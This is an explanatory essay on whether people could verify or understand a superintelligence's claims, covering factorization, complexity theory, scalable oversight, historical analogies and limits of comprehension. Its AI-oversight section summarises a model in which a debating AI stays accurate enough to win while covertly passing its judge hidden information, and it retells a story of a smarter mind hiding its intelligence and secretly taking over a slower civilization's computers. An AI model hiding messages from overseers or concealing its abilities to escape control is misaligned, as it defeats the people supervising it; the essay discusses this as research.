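# Can people check or understand what a superintelligence knows?

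## What is the difference between checking a claim and understanding it?

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. It would know or be able to work out much that people could not, a situation called an epistemic asymmetry. Smaller asymmetries are common, such as those between a patient and a surgeon or between most taxpayers and a tax lawyer. The weaker party is not always helpless, and how much it can do depends on the kind of claim the stronger party makes.

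In *On the Factoring of Large Numbers* (1903), the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1, which is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He first searched for a factor by sifting the first sixteen million whole numbers, without finding one. He then tried to write the number as a difference of two squares, because x² − y² equals (x − y) × (x + y). He narrowed the candidates for x by working out which remainders x could leave when divided by 5, 7, 8, 13 and a few larger numbers. This led him to 381,015,982,504² − 380,822,274,783², which gave him the factors. The usual story is that the search took him "three years of Sundays". The historian Leo Corry, in *Hunting Prime Numbers*, traces that figure to a single and not very reliable source, the mathematician Eric Temple Bell, though he does not doubt that the computation was long.

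Checking the result by hand takes perhaps a quarter of an hour: multiply the two factors and compare the answer with 2⁶⁷ − 1. People who do this don't need to trust Cole, but they still don't know how he found the factors. Computer scientists call the strong party that makes a claim the prover, and the weaker party that checks it the verifier. Here Cole was the prover, and anyone who can do long multiplication could be the verifier.

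### Three separate questions

A verifier can ask whether a claim like Cole's is true, why it is true, and what else its author can do. Verification means establishing that a claim is true, whether or not one understands why. Understanding means grasping why a claim is true well enough to explain, use and extend it. The author's other abilities are a separate question. The history of 2⁶⁷ − 1 shows that answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered.

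In 1876 the French mathematician Édouard Lucas showed that 2^67 − 1 was composite (that it had factors other than 1 and itself), but PrimePages' *193707721* records that he did so without finding any of those factors. For 27 years, mathematicians had grounds for believing that the factors existed but could not name one. Similarly, in November 2026 software certified a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human yet fully understood the proof.

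People can also follow a reason for something that is false. In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne published a list of exponents n, including 67, for which he said 2ⁿ − 1 is prime. According to Corry, the historian Stillman Drake worked out that Mersenne had apparently required n to differ by exactly 1 from a power of 2, or by exactly 3 from a power of 4. The rule is easy to grasp, and it explains why 67 made the list, since 67 is 64 + 3. But meeting the rule does not make 2ⁿ − 1 prime, and 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime. Nobody can understand why a false claim is true, but people can feel they have followed a wrong explanation as readily as a right one. A clear explanation from a superintelligence would therefore not be enough to show that its claim is true.

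Checking one result doesn't establish what else its author can do. Cole notes that Lucas's calculations indicated that both 2⁶⁷ − 1 and 2⁸⁹ − 1 were composite. Lucas was right about the first, but 2⁸⁹ − 1 is prime, so anyone who had confirmed his first result and therefore trusted the second would have been wrong. Similarly, Cole's audience could be certain that he had factored 2⁶⁷ − 1, but could only guess which other numbers he could factor.

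People still use an author's record in place of a check, often sensibly. In the blog post *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, discusses a run of mathematical results that the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic published that autumn. He writes that he now assumes any proof directly from either company is correct unless he hears otherwise, and that understanding the solutions may take years. His assumption is reasonable because the companies have repeatedly backed their claims with proofs that software had checked. But he is still relying on their record, and relying on Lucas's record would have given the wrong answer about 2⁸⁹ − 1.

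### When checking is easier than finding

Cole's result took so much longer to find than to check that one might expect checking to always be easier. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require, has a precise version of this idea.

Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* defines two classes of yes-or-no problems. P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. NP contains the problems for which every correct "yes" has a short certificate, a piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly, and for which no certificate can make a false "yes" pass. For example, "Does this number have a factor between 1 and one billion?" is in NP because the factor itself is the certificate. Every problem in P is also in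 NP, because a verifier who can solve the problem quickly needs no certificate. Nobody has proved whether the two classes are the same. If they are, then whenever a computer can check a "yes" quickly, it can also find it quickly in this technical sense.

Most experts believe that P and NP differ, and therefore that finding a solution is generally harder than checking one, but this is unproven. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that they differ at 96% in November 2026. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow the best methods for one central NP problem must be. He raised it a point when both companies published proofs of an algebraic analogue of the P ≠ NP conjecture.

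The gap sometimes closes for particular problems. Mathematicians have known since the mid-1970s that every prime number has a short certificate proving that it is prime. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) recounts how, in 2002, three computer scientists at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur found a fast way to tell whether a number is prime without a certificate. Someone could also find a fast way to factor numbers. The security of RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on the difficulty of undoing a multiplication like Cole's, and nobody has proved that this will always be difficult. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption systems in current use, although Tangermann (2026), in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*,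 reports that no AI company had publicly announced an algorithm that breaks RSA-type encryption.

None of this matters much for verification. Even if factoring turns out to be easy, checking a factorization by multiplying will be no harder than before. A more serious limitation is that the definition of NP guarantees certificates only for "yes" answers, and many important claims are "no" answers, such as the claim that no better option exists or that there is no flaw.

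Eurasia Review describes a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that Keld Helsgaun found on 18 March 2003. Its length was 855,597 units on a mathematical map. Anyone with the data could confirm that the route visited every place and add up the distances, but proving that no route was shorter took much more work. By June 2003 researchers had shown that any route must be at least 855,528 units long, which was 69 units less than Helsgaun's. On 20 May 2004 they proved that his route was the shortest possible, after a computation that would have taken one computer of the time about 85 years.

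The claim that a piece of software has no security flaw is of the same kind. One working attack refutes it, but confirming it means ruling out every attack, including those nobody has thought of yet. For some claims of this kind, a verifier can do much better by questioning the prover, a method computer scientists call an interactive proof. But this requires the claim to have a precise mathematical form, and many claims don't.

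Suppose that a superintelligence proposes a tax reform and claims that it will halve poverty within twenty years without slowing growth. Reading the proposal is easier than writing it, but checking the claim requires predicting how millions of people will respond, which is most of the work of designing the reform. The same is true of a long-term plan for a company or an army. Even afterwards, people would see only what happened under the reform and would have to estimate what would have happened without it. No theorem rules out an easy check in such cases, but nobody knows of one, and the fact that factoring has an easy check is no reason to expect one here.

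### Five ways to check a claim

It helps to sort claims by the best available check: calculation, formal proof, experiment, waiting for the outcome, or judgement alone.

Checking a claim is most straightforward when it only takes a calculation. The verifier follows a fixed procedure, and the result doesn't depend on the prover's honesty or intelligence. The verifier still has to keep track of what the calculation shows. For example, multiplying Cole's two factors shows that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite, but showing that the factors are prime takes a separate check.

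In a formal proof, every step follows from earlier ones by explicit rules, so software can check it line by line. Programs that do this are called proof assistants, and the best known is Lean. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) argues that for most of the history of mathematics, convincing people of a result and explaining it were the same act, because only someone who followed the reasoning could check it, and that Lean has separated the two. This is right about proofs, but calculation had separated them long before, as it did for Cole's audience. Lean also cannot confirm that the statement in the computer file is the one people care about, so a person has to check that.

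Claims about the physical world usually need experiments, which cost money, take as long as cells or patients take to respond, and give noisy results. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that progress in fields where evaluation is automatic does not carry over to tasks that need real-world experiments, according to Infobae's *Un matemático de Anthropic usó Claude para demostrar la hipótesis de Riemann* (2026). He may be wrong about what AI systems will be able to do, but checking claims in these two kinds of field would still differ. Even if a system became as good at medicine as current systems are at mathematics, both the system and the people deciding whether to believe it would have to wait for clinical trials.

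Some claims can be checked mostly by waiting. According to Infobae, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness will be relics of the past in less than a decade. People can argue about how plausible this is, and partial evidence will come in sooner, but the real check is to see whether hospitals are still treating these illnesses in ten years. Waiting is reliable when the outcome is easy to see, but it is useless when people have to act before then, and dangerous when the outcome is an irreversible disaster.

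Finally, people can assess some claims only by judgement, such as the claim that a settlement is fair or that a risk is worth taking. No procedure or outcome would settle these claims, so the verifier has only their own opinion to go on. A prover that is much better at argument may be able to change that opinion whether or not the claim is right.

Most claims of practical importance have parts that need different kinds of checking. If an AI system recommends a new drug, chemists can calculate some of the molecule's properties, and a trial can test whether patients recover. Whether the drug causes harm thirty years later can only be learned by waiting, and whether the benefit justifies the price is a matter of judgement. Checking one part well does little to verify the others. It can even mislead people if their justified confidence in the chemistry leads them to trust a recommendation that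 depends mostly on the other parts.

### How the problem entered AI research

AI researchers know this problem as scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes how the term's meaning has shifted. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues used it for the problem of training AI systems well with limited human supervision, where the scarce resource was people's time. By 2022 Bowman and colleagues were defining it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, which would remain a problem even if the supervisors had unlimited time. The term now means, much as in 2022, methods by which people supervise systems that outperform them at the task being supervised.

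Most proposed methods aim to check claims. One of them is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study a mathematical model of debate in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. In their model, a debater can keep its claims accurate enough to win and still use the remaining leeway to pass the judge information on an unrelated matter. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They did not test this on working AI systems, but the model shows that a judge can reach the right verdict on a claim without knowing what else the debater was doing.

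Bodkin and colleagues are more concerned with understanding. They know of no documented case of a leading AI company using this kind of scalable oversight method in production, and they expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before any single piece is too hard for an expert to understand. Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, meaning that the AI completed most of a task while a person supervised, corrected and approved the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of that without understanding the output.

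Their remedy is an oral examination in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research would explain it to independent auditors without help from an AI. Work on the research would stop if they could not explain it. For the inner workings of the models and the root causes of their behaviour, the auditors would require no more understanding than the industry as a whole has.

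## What does the comparison with explaining physics to earlier people show?

An oral examination of this kind works only if people can understand the research. A superintelligence might be the only one able to explain its research, and people might not be able to follow the explanation. Writers on AI often approach this problem by imagining modern people explaining their technology to people of the past.

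### The thought experiments

In Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, a 2015 encyclopedia entry, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines people in the eleventh century who want to cool a house. They could understand why running cold river water over nearby surfaces would help. But they wouldn't recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution unless someone ran the machine or explained it. A companion entry, *strong uncontainability*, names some of the facts they would lack, such as the relation between pressure and temperature. Without those facts, even a clever person who happened to imagine the exact blueprint would have no reason to expect it to cool anything.

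The scene leaves out a running machine, which would let people verify that it cools the house, and an explanation, which would help them understand why. The thought experiment shows that a correct answer can look worthless to people who can neither test nor follow it, but it doesn't show that they could never learn to follow it.

Yudkowsky's *Archimedes’s Chronophone* (2007) describes a different obstacle. A modern person can speak to Archimedes through a device that transmits the thinking behind a remark instead of its words. If the speaker says that the Earth circles the Sun, Archimedes hears that the Sun circles the Earth, because the speaker is repeating the accepted view of their time and the device substitutes the accepted view of his. To send him anything new, the speaker must have doubted or worked out something for themselves. A superintelligence would face no such restriction, so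 the story is little help in judging whether people could follow its explanations. But it does illustrate the difference between having a conclusion and knowing how to reach it. If Archimedes believed that the Earth moves only because a voice told him so, his belief would be true, but he could not defend it or build on it.

In *That Alien Message* (2008), humans are the stronger side. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second, delivering 4,194,304 bits in about a month and a half. Similar messages follow every ten years. Scientists work out that the messages are pictures of a world with five spatial dimensions, and they infer much of its physics. Much later they realise that the senders are trying to teach them the word "rock". The senders' greatest scientists might be no better than human undergraduates, and they think far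 more slowly. Humanity hides its intelligence, talks its way onto the senders' computer network and builds microscopic machines in their world. This takes half a billion years of human time, which is only three days for the senders, and they never suspect anything.

Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that a superintelligence would learn far more from its data than people do. He suggests that one watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. A story can't establish this, since its author decides how easy the senders' physics is to guess. But it does raise a difficulty that is missing from the air conditioner example. The senders might have understood much of what humanity knew if someone had taught them patiently, but they had three days and nobody wanted to teach them.

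### Teaching someone how an air conditioner works

Suppose instead that the teacher is willing and has plenty of time. They need to explain an air conditioner, in which a refrigerant, a fluid that boils at a low temperature, flows around a loop of pipe. Indoors, the refrigerant boils and absorbs heat from the room. A compressor then squeezes the gas, which makes it hotter than the outdoor air, so it gives off heat outside and turns back into a liquid. The liquid passes through a narrow valve, which lowers its pressure so that it can boil indoors again.

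Someone from the eleventh century already knows about boiling, bellows and the cooling effect of wet cloth. The teacher could build on this in the following order.

| What the listener needs to learn | What the teacher could show | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Evaporation takes up heat | Water in a jar cools when the jar stands in a breeze wrapped in wet cloth | Nothing |
| Air heats up when something squeezes it quickly | Dry tinder catches fire when a tight piston shoots down a closed tube | That other gases behave the same way |
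| A liquid boils at a lower temperature when the pressure on it falls | Water that has just stopped boiling in a strong, sealed flask boils again when someone cools the top | That the cold works by lowering the pressure, until the listener has a pump to test this |
| Some substances boil well below room temperature, and pressure can turn them back into liquids | A refrigerant that the teacher has brought boils in a cool room and leaves frost on its container | What the substance is and how to make it |
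| Work can move heat from a cool place to a warmer one | One pipe grows hot and another cold while the compressor runs | The exact amounts of heat and work, until the listener can measure them |

The order matters because the last step makes little sense without the earlier ones. But some modern knowledge is unnecessary. The teacher could leave out electricity, for example, because a water wheel could drive the compressor.

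The quantities would be harder to teach. The climate website Skeptical Science describes an air conditioner as a heat engine run backwards, and defines its efficiency as the heat it removes from the house divided by the work it needs. The theoretical maximum is Tc/(Th − Tc), where Tc and Th are the indoor and outdoor temperatures, measured from absolute zero. For a room at 25°C on a 35°C day, that is 298/10, or about 30 units of heat for each unit of work. Real machines remove perhaps three or four. The listener might reasonably suspect a trick, since the machine appears to give out more energy than anyone puts in. They would need thermometers and careful measurements to see that it only moves heat that was already there, and a theory that physicists worked out in the nineteenth century to see where the maximum comes from.

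Even then, the listener could ask why squeezing a gas heats it. The modern answer is that the moving piston speeds up the gas's molecules, but nothing in the table shows that molecules exist. Some physicists still doubted that they did in 1902, when, according to Wikipedia's *Air conditioning*, Willis Carrier invented the first modern electrical air conditioner. People can therefore understand a machine well enough to build and improve it while the deeper explanation is still disputed. A listener who had finished these lessons would partly understand the machine. They could explain the cycle and perhaps repair a leaking pipe, but could not design a better refrigerant.

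### Knowledge gaps and capacity gaps

The earlier person and the physics teacher differ in what they have learned. Teaching can close this knowledge gap, but teaching alone cannot close a capacity gap, which is a difference in what two minds can learn or hold.

The historical comparison involves only a knowledge gap. As *strong uncontainability* points out, both sides are *Homo sapiens*, and a thousand years is too short a time for human brains to have changed much. Most people in the past lacked the reading and arithmetic needed to learn physics, but schooling can teach both. The 1901 census of British India found that only about one person in twenty could read and write. India then gained universities and laboratories, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device that its own scientists had built.

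The comparison is good evidence that people, given time and a willing teacher, can learn things that would have astonished their ancestors. But it provides almost no evidence about whether people could learn what a superintelligence knows, because it assumes that teacher and student have the same kind of mind. Philosophers disagree about whether another mind could, even in principle, understand things that people lack the capacity to understand. Researchers have begun to study the practical question by having AI systems teach human experts.

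Others compare people with animals instead. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) describes how some people respond when others call a superintelligence's supposed feats physically impossible. They argue that a chimpanzee in a tree might feel safe from humans because it could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. This comparison assumes that a superintelligence would be to people roughly what people are to chimpanzees. But people have language, writing and mathematics, which let them work through ideas too long to hold in mind at once, and chimpanzees have nothing comparable. These tools might let people follow anything given enough time, or they might also have limits, as the comparison assumes.

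It also confuses prediction with understanding. People in the eleventh century could not have predicted helicopters either, but they could have learned how one works. No amount of teaching would get the chimpanzee to understand the helicopter, which suggests a gap in capacity. Such a gap would prevent understanding, but it would not rule out every kind of check. A chimpanzee in a hot building could still find out for itself that one room is cooler than another.

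### Three real cases

In January 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras with little formal training in mathematics, sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy a long list of formulas without proofs. One of them was

1/(1 + e^(−2π)/(1 + e^(−4π)/(1 + …))) = (√((5 + √5)/2) − (√5 + 1)/2) × e^(2π/5),

where the fraction on the left continues forever in the same pattern. Anyone with a table of logarithms can work out both sides, and each comes to about 0.998136. That makes a coincidence unlikely, but it isn't a proof. Hardy recognised some of the results in the letter and managed to prove others, but he later wrote that a few formulas of this kind had defeated him completely. He believed them anyway, because if they were false "no one would have had the imagination to invent them". The English mathematician G. N. Watson published a proof of this formula in 1929.

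Hardy was right about the formula, but his argument was not safe. In the same letter, Ramanujan falsely claimed to have a nearly exact formula for the number of primes below any given number. Hardy also recalled that Ramanujan arrived at his results through a mixture of argument, intuition and guesswork from examples, and could not give a coherent account of how he did so. A superintelligence might have the same difficulty, in which case people would have to find the explanation themselves even if the system was willing to teach.

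People refused to act on strong evidence in the case of Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician at the Vienna General Hospital. Doctors and medical students, who also dissected corpses, worked in one of the hospital's two maternity clinics, and midwives, who did not, worked in the other. From 1841 to 1846, 9.9% of mothers died in the doctors' clinic, against 3.9% in the midwives' clinic. In 1847 a colleague of Semmelweis died after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy, and his body showed the same signs of disease as the mothers' bodies. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying particles from corpses to their patients, and in May he had them start washing their hands in chlorinated lime solution. The death rate in their clinic fell from 18.3% in April to 2.2% in June and 1.2% in July. In 1848 it was 1.3%, about the same as in the midwives' clinic.

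Many leading doctors still rejected his conclusion. They had no accepted account of how an invisible trace of dead matter could kill a healthy woman, and most of them blamed childbed fever on bad air or a combination of causes. They also resisted because Semmelweis didn't publish his full account until 1861 and was telling doctors that they had killed their own patients. His explanation was also partly wrong, since he blamed decaying matter rather than the bacteria that Louis Pasteur identified in patients in 1879. But people at the hospital didn't need the right explanation to see that washing hands saved lives. People could make the same mistake with a superintelligence if they refused to act on anything it told them until they understood it.

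Christopher Columbus exploited the opposite mistake. In 1503 he ran his last two ships aground in Jamaica, and his crew came to depend on the islanders for food. When the islanders grew unwilling to supply more, Columbus found a lunar eclipse predicted in an almanac for 29 February 1504. According to his son, he told the islanders that God was angry with them and would show it in the moon that night. The moon darkened, and the frightened islanders promised him food. Columbus withdrew to his cabin until the eclipse was about to end, then came out and announced that God had forgiven them.

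The islanders had verified the prediction as well as anyone could, but they wrongly thought this also verified the story about God. Evidence favours one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first. An eclipse that night was just as likely if Columbus had an almanac as if he spoke for an angry God, so seeing it could not help the islanders choose between the two, even if they had thought of both. Asking him to darken the moon again the next night would have been a better test, because an almanac would not have helped him do it. The astronomers who calculated the almanac had also relied on a false explanation, because their tables assumed that the Sun and planets circled the Earth.

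A correct prediction therefore does not verify the explanation that comes with it. If a superintelligence correctly forecast a financial crisis and said that a particular bank had caused it, the crisis would confirm the forecast but not necessarily the claim about the bank. To check that claim, people would need a further test for which the system's explanation and rival explanations predicted different results.

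### Why a teachable invention can still come as a surprise

Even if people could understand every invention of a superintelligence once taught, they might not be able to anticipate any of them. Another version of the thought experiment involves a nuclear bomb and a person from the sixteenth century who knew about guns. With enough schooling, that person could probably learn how a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, releasing more neutrons that split other nuclei. But this ability to learn would not have helped sixteenth-century England in a war against the present-day United States, because England's commanders would have had to prepare for the bomb before anyone explained it to them.

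Anticipation is harder than understanding because it requires people to find the idea on their own. Arbital uses the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. Anyone who could predict exactly where it would move could play at least as well as it did by making the moves they predicted. A weaker player can often see why a winning move worked by studying it after the game, when it is too late to respond.

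What people already know can rule out some surprises. As *strong uncontainability* notes, people understand the rules of chemistry well enough to be confident that no intelligence could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. They understand human psychology much less well and have often discovered surprising ways to influence one another, so nobody can be nearly as confident about what a superintelligence could persuade people to do.

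## Could there be truths that no person can understand?

Teaching can close a gap in knowledge, but it could not get people to understand a truth beyond human comprehension. Whether such truths exist depends partly on what "beyond comprehension" means. Some things are hard to understand because nobody has explained them well, and others because they would take more than a lifetime to work through. There may also be truths that involve concepts a human mind cannot form.

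### Three senses of "beyond comprehension"

In an interview with Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the University of Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt imagined a strange proof of a hard theorem, written in Lean without comments. It would be very hard to extract an argument that people could follow, but the ideas might be well within a good graduate student's reach once someone had extracted them.

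Proofs by people can have the same problem. Grant Sanderson, who makes educational videos about mathematics, gave an example in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It was the proof that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle whether any size of infinity lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. Part of the proof uses forcing, a method that is notoriously hard to explain. The mathematician Timothy Chow called this an unsolved problem of exposition, because mathematicians had proved the result but could not say clearly why it was true, and he offered a partial solution.

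A proof's length can also be an obstacle. According to the four colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Its proof, which Litt describes as "inhuman", relies on a computer to work through well over a thousand cases. Few people would want to follow them all, though a person could follow any one of them.

Much longer proofs are possible. Before anyone had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, the mathematician David Bachman pointed out in *The Leiden Declaration* that its shortest proof might be 10 billion lines long. Someone who read one line per second without sleeping would need 317 years to finish it. The proof that appeared in November 2026 has roughly 17 million lines, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Reading it at one line per minute for eight hours a day would take 97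 years. But in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the blogger Zvi quotes the proof's author, who has a hunch that it "will be massively simplified". If so, the proof may be hard to understand only because it is badly explained.

If a person's mind could not form the concepts that an explanation needs, a longer life or a better teacher would not help. Nobody can explain a concept that no human mind can form, because they would have to grasp it first. Arguments about such concepts therefore rely on comparisons with other minds.

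It can be hard to tell which obstacle people are facing, or whether there is anything to understand. Sanderson mentions a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a problem about how addition and multiplication of whole numbers are related. Shinichi Mochizuki based the proof on a large new theory of his own, and other mathematicians took a long time even to work out what he was saying. Sanderson thinks the proof is probably wrong. If people can't follow a superintelligence's argument, that isn't a sign that the argument is deep.

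### The case for limits

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the standard account of conceptual limits in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. Closure varies between minds, so a monkey may be able to grasp something that a rat cannot. Closure also doesn't affect what exists, since electrons are real even though monkeys cannot think about them.

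McGinn argued that people are cognitively closed to the explanation of consciousness, meaning that their minds cannot grasp it. He assumed that some natural property of the brain produces conscious experience, and considered two ways people might discover it. Introspection gives them access to their experiences but not to the brain processes behind them. Observing the brain gives them only facts about matter in space, and he thought that theories built to explain such facts would never need to mention consciousness. If these are the only two ways to discover the property, and neither works, people will never understand it.

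The weakest step in McGinn's argument is the claim about theories. Physicists started from ordinary observations and arrived at curved spacetime and quantum states, which are very unlike anything people perceive. McGinn needs to explain why people studying the brain couldn't make a similar leap. The philosopher Daniel Dennett also objected to the comparison with monkeys, because monkeys can't understand questions about electrons, let alone the answers, while people do understand the question of how the brain produces experience. This weakens the analogy, but people might still be able to understand a question and not its answer.

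The linguist Noam Chomsky made a similar distinction in the 1970s between problems, which people can at least see how to approach, and mysteries, which remain as obscure as when people first raised them. He expects mysteries to exist because of human biology. On his account, children can learn a language from limited evidence because their minds consider only certain kinds of grammar. The same restriction that makes this learning fast would make other kinds of grammar hard or impossible to learn. Chomsky thinks scientific ability works in much the same way. He also notes that a rat can learn many mazes, but not one in which the correct turns depend on prime numbers.

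This is a good reason to think that the unaided human mind has limits, but those limits may not apply to people who have writing, mathematics and computers. Nobody can picture a space with ten dimensions, for example, but mathematicians prove theorems about such spaces.

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued from differences among people instead. He noted that people with a permanent mental age of nine cannot understand general relativity. If everyone were like this, relativity would still be true, but nobody could understand it. A philosopher in that world who claimed that reality contains only what people can conceive of would be wrong and could not discover the mistake. Nagel thought ordinary adults might be in the same position with other truths. His argument can't prove that they are, but it shows that feeling able to understand everything is poor evidence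 of being able to.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy applied the idea to AI in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He argued that advanced systems would be unable to explain some of their decisions accurately, and that people would be unable to understand some of the accurate explanations. If a decision depends on billions of numbers inside a system, an explanation that includes them all is too long for anyone to take in, and one that leaves some out is not completely accurate.

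Complete accuracy is a very demanding standard. Physicists understand why a heated gas expands without tracking its molecules, and people can generally explain, use and extend an idea while ignoring most of the detail. Yampolskiy's argument is more worrying when the omitted detail matters. If an AI system gives a simplified reason for refusing someone a loan, the applicant may have no way to tell whether the explanation left out the deciding factor.

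### The case against limits

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any other mind could understand. On his view, people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising them, and this process can reach every kind of explanation. A superintelligence might think faster and remember more, but people could make up the difference with computers. Deutsch regards the opposite view as little better than belief in the supernatural, because it places part of the world beyond explanation.

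That last charge is unfair. McGinn claims only that people may be unable to grasp the explanation of consciousness, not that there is none. Monkeys cannot think about electrons, yet electrons are not supernatural. Deutsch would reply that people, unlike monkeys, are universal explainers. His case therefore depends on whether that is true, and the main support for it comes from the theory of computation.

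In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing analysed what a person does when calculating with pencil and paper, and used this to define a simple kind of machine. He showed that one such machine, now called a universal Turing machine, can carry out any computation that any other can, given enough time and memory. A person can follow the machine's rules by hand. If a superintelligence is a computer program, a person with enough paper and time could carry out every step of its thinking. On this argument, the superintelligence differs from people only in speed and memory.

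However, the time required would be impractical. A single modern AI chip can perform about a thousand trillion arithmetic operations in one second. A person doing one operation per second would need about 32 million years to do the same work. Even if the argument is sound and people can conceive of every truth, some truths would still take far too long to work through.

It also assumes that someone who carries out every step will understand the result. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for manipulating the symbols. The answers are perfect, but the person doesn't understand them. Some philosophers reply that the whole system of person, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Even if they are right, the person still doesn't, and the question here is what people can understand.

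Mathematicians have experienced the difference between checking a proof and understanding it. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says Peter Scholze spent much of 2019 on a proof and still had "small lingering doubts" about it. A team led by Johan Commelin then checked the proof in Lean and simplified it, without fully understanding it. Live Science describes papers with 20 authors who each understand their own part, while nobody understands the whole. It is debatable whether people understand such a result, even though somebody understands each part.

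A speaker in Fortune (2026) describes understanding something as making it "fit in your brain" so well that you could regenerate the result from the idea. People can write down the steps of an argument, but this kind of understanding has to be in someone's head. Litt says that telling his students how to think about a mathematical object gives them only a hint, which they have to work out by working with the object themselves. He concludes that an AI system cannot understand something for him, and doubts that even one better than him in every respect would make understanding much easier.

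Defenders of universality can answer that people fit large ideas in their minds by finding better concepts. Sanderson suggests that Fermat's Last Theorem might have an elementary proof that runs to thousands of incoherent pages, while the theory of elliptic curves shows more cleanly why it is true. A mathematician who has mastered that theory can treat a long stretch of reasoning as one familiar idea. This is probably the best reason for optimism, but it holds only if a suitable concept exists and people can learn it.

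A common objection in online discussions is that universality seems to fail even among humans. Critics ask whether someone with an IQ of 70 could understand anything given enough time and, if not, at what IQ this becomes possible and why ten more points would make such a difference. Computers do have such a threshold, since a small change in design can turn a limited calculator into a universal machine. But that threshold concerns which computations a machine can carry out, and nobody has proved that there is a similar one for understanding. Deutsch may therefore be right, but the theory of computation doesn't establish it. A defender could also say that nearly everyone is universal and that people differ only in speed, memory and interest, though testing this would take far more teaching than anyone has received.

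### Short theorems with enormous proofs

Philosophers have not settled whether some concepts are beyond people, but mathematicians have proved that some theorems are far shorter than any of their proofs. This is true for any consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and written so that a computer can check any proof from them. For such axioms, no function f that a computer could calculate gives a limit f(n) such that every theorem n symbols long has a proof of at most f(n) symbols.

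If there were such a function, a computer could decide whether any statement is provable:

1. Count the statement's symbols and calculate f(n).
2. List every string of symbols up to that length. There are finitely many, because the alphabet is finite.
3. Check each string to see whether it is a proof of the statement.
4. If one of them is, the statement is provable. If none is, it has no proof at all, because any theorem of its length would have had one on the list.

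The search might take longer than the age of the universe, but it would always end with the right answer. In 1936 Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church independently showed that no procedure can always decide whether a statement is provable, so f cannot exist. However fast a computable function grows, some theorems have no proof within the limit it sets. Even if f(n) were a 1 followed by (1 trillion)ⁿ zeros, the shortest proofs of some theorems would be longer.

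Also in 1936, the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel showed how to construct such theorems and how stronger axioms can shorten their proofs. One example is the statement "This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic shorter than a googolplex symbols." Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and a googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If the statement had a proof that short, it would be false, and Peano arithmetic would contradict itself. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the statement has no proof that short and is therefore true.

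The argument takes only a few lines, but it assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot itself prove. One can still prove the statement without that assumption by listing every string shorter than a googolplex symbols and checking that none of them proves it. The record of these checks is a valid proof in Peano arithmetic, but it is more than a googolplex symbols long.

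Gödel's speed-up theorem generalises the example. For any computable function, moving to a suitably stronger system can shorten the proofs of some theorems so much that applying the function to the new length still gives a number smaller than the old length. The American mathematician Harvey Friedman found more natural cases. One is a theorem about trees, which are branching diagrams without loops. In any long enough sequence of trees where the k-th tree has no more than k + 10 points, one of the trees fits inside a later one. This has a short proof from stronger axioms. In Peano arithmetic, however, the shortest proof is at least as long as the number one gets by starting with 1 and replacing the current number with 2 raised to that number, a thousand times over. The first four replacements give 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the fifth gives a number with 19,729 digits.

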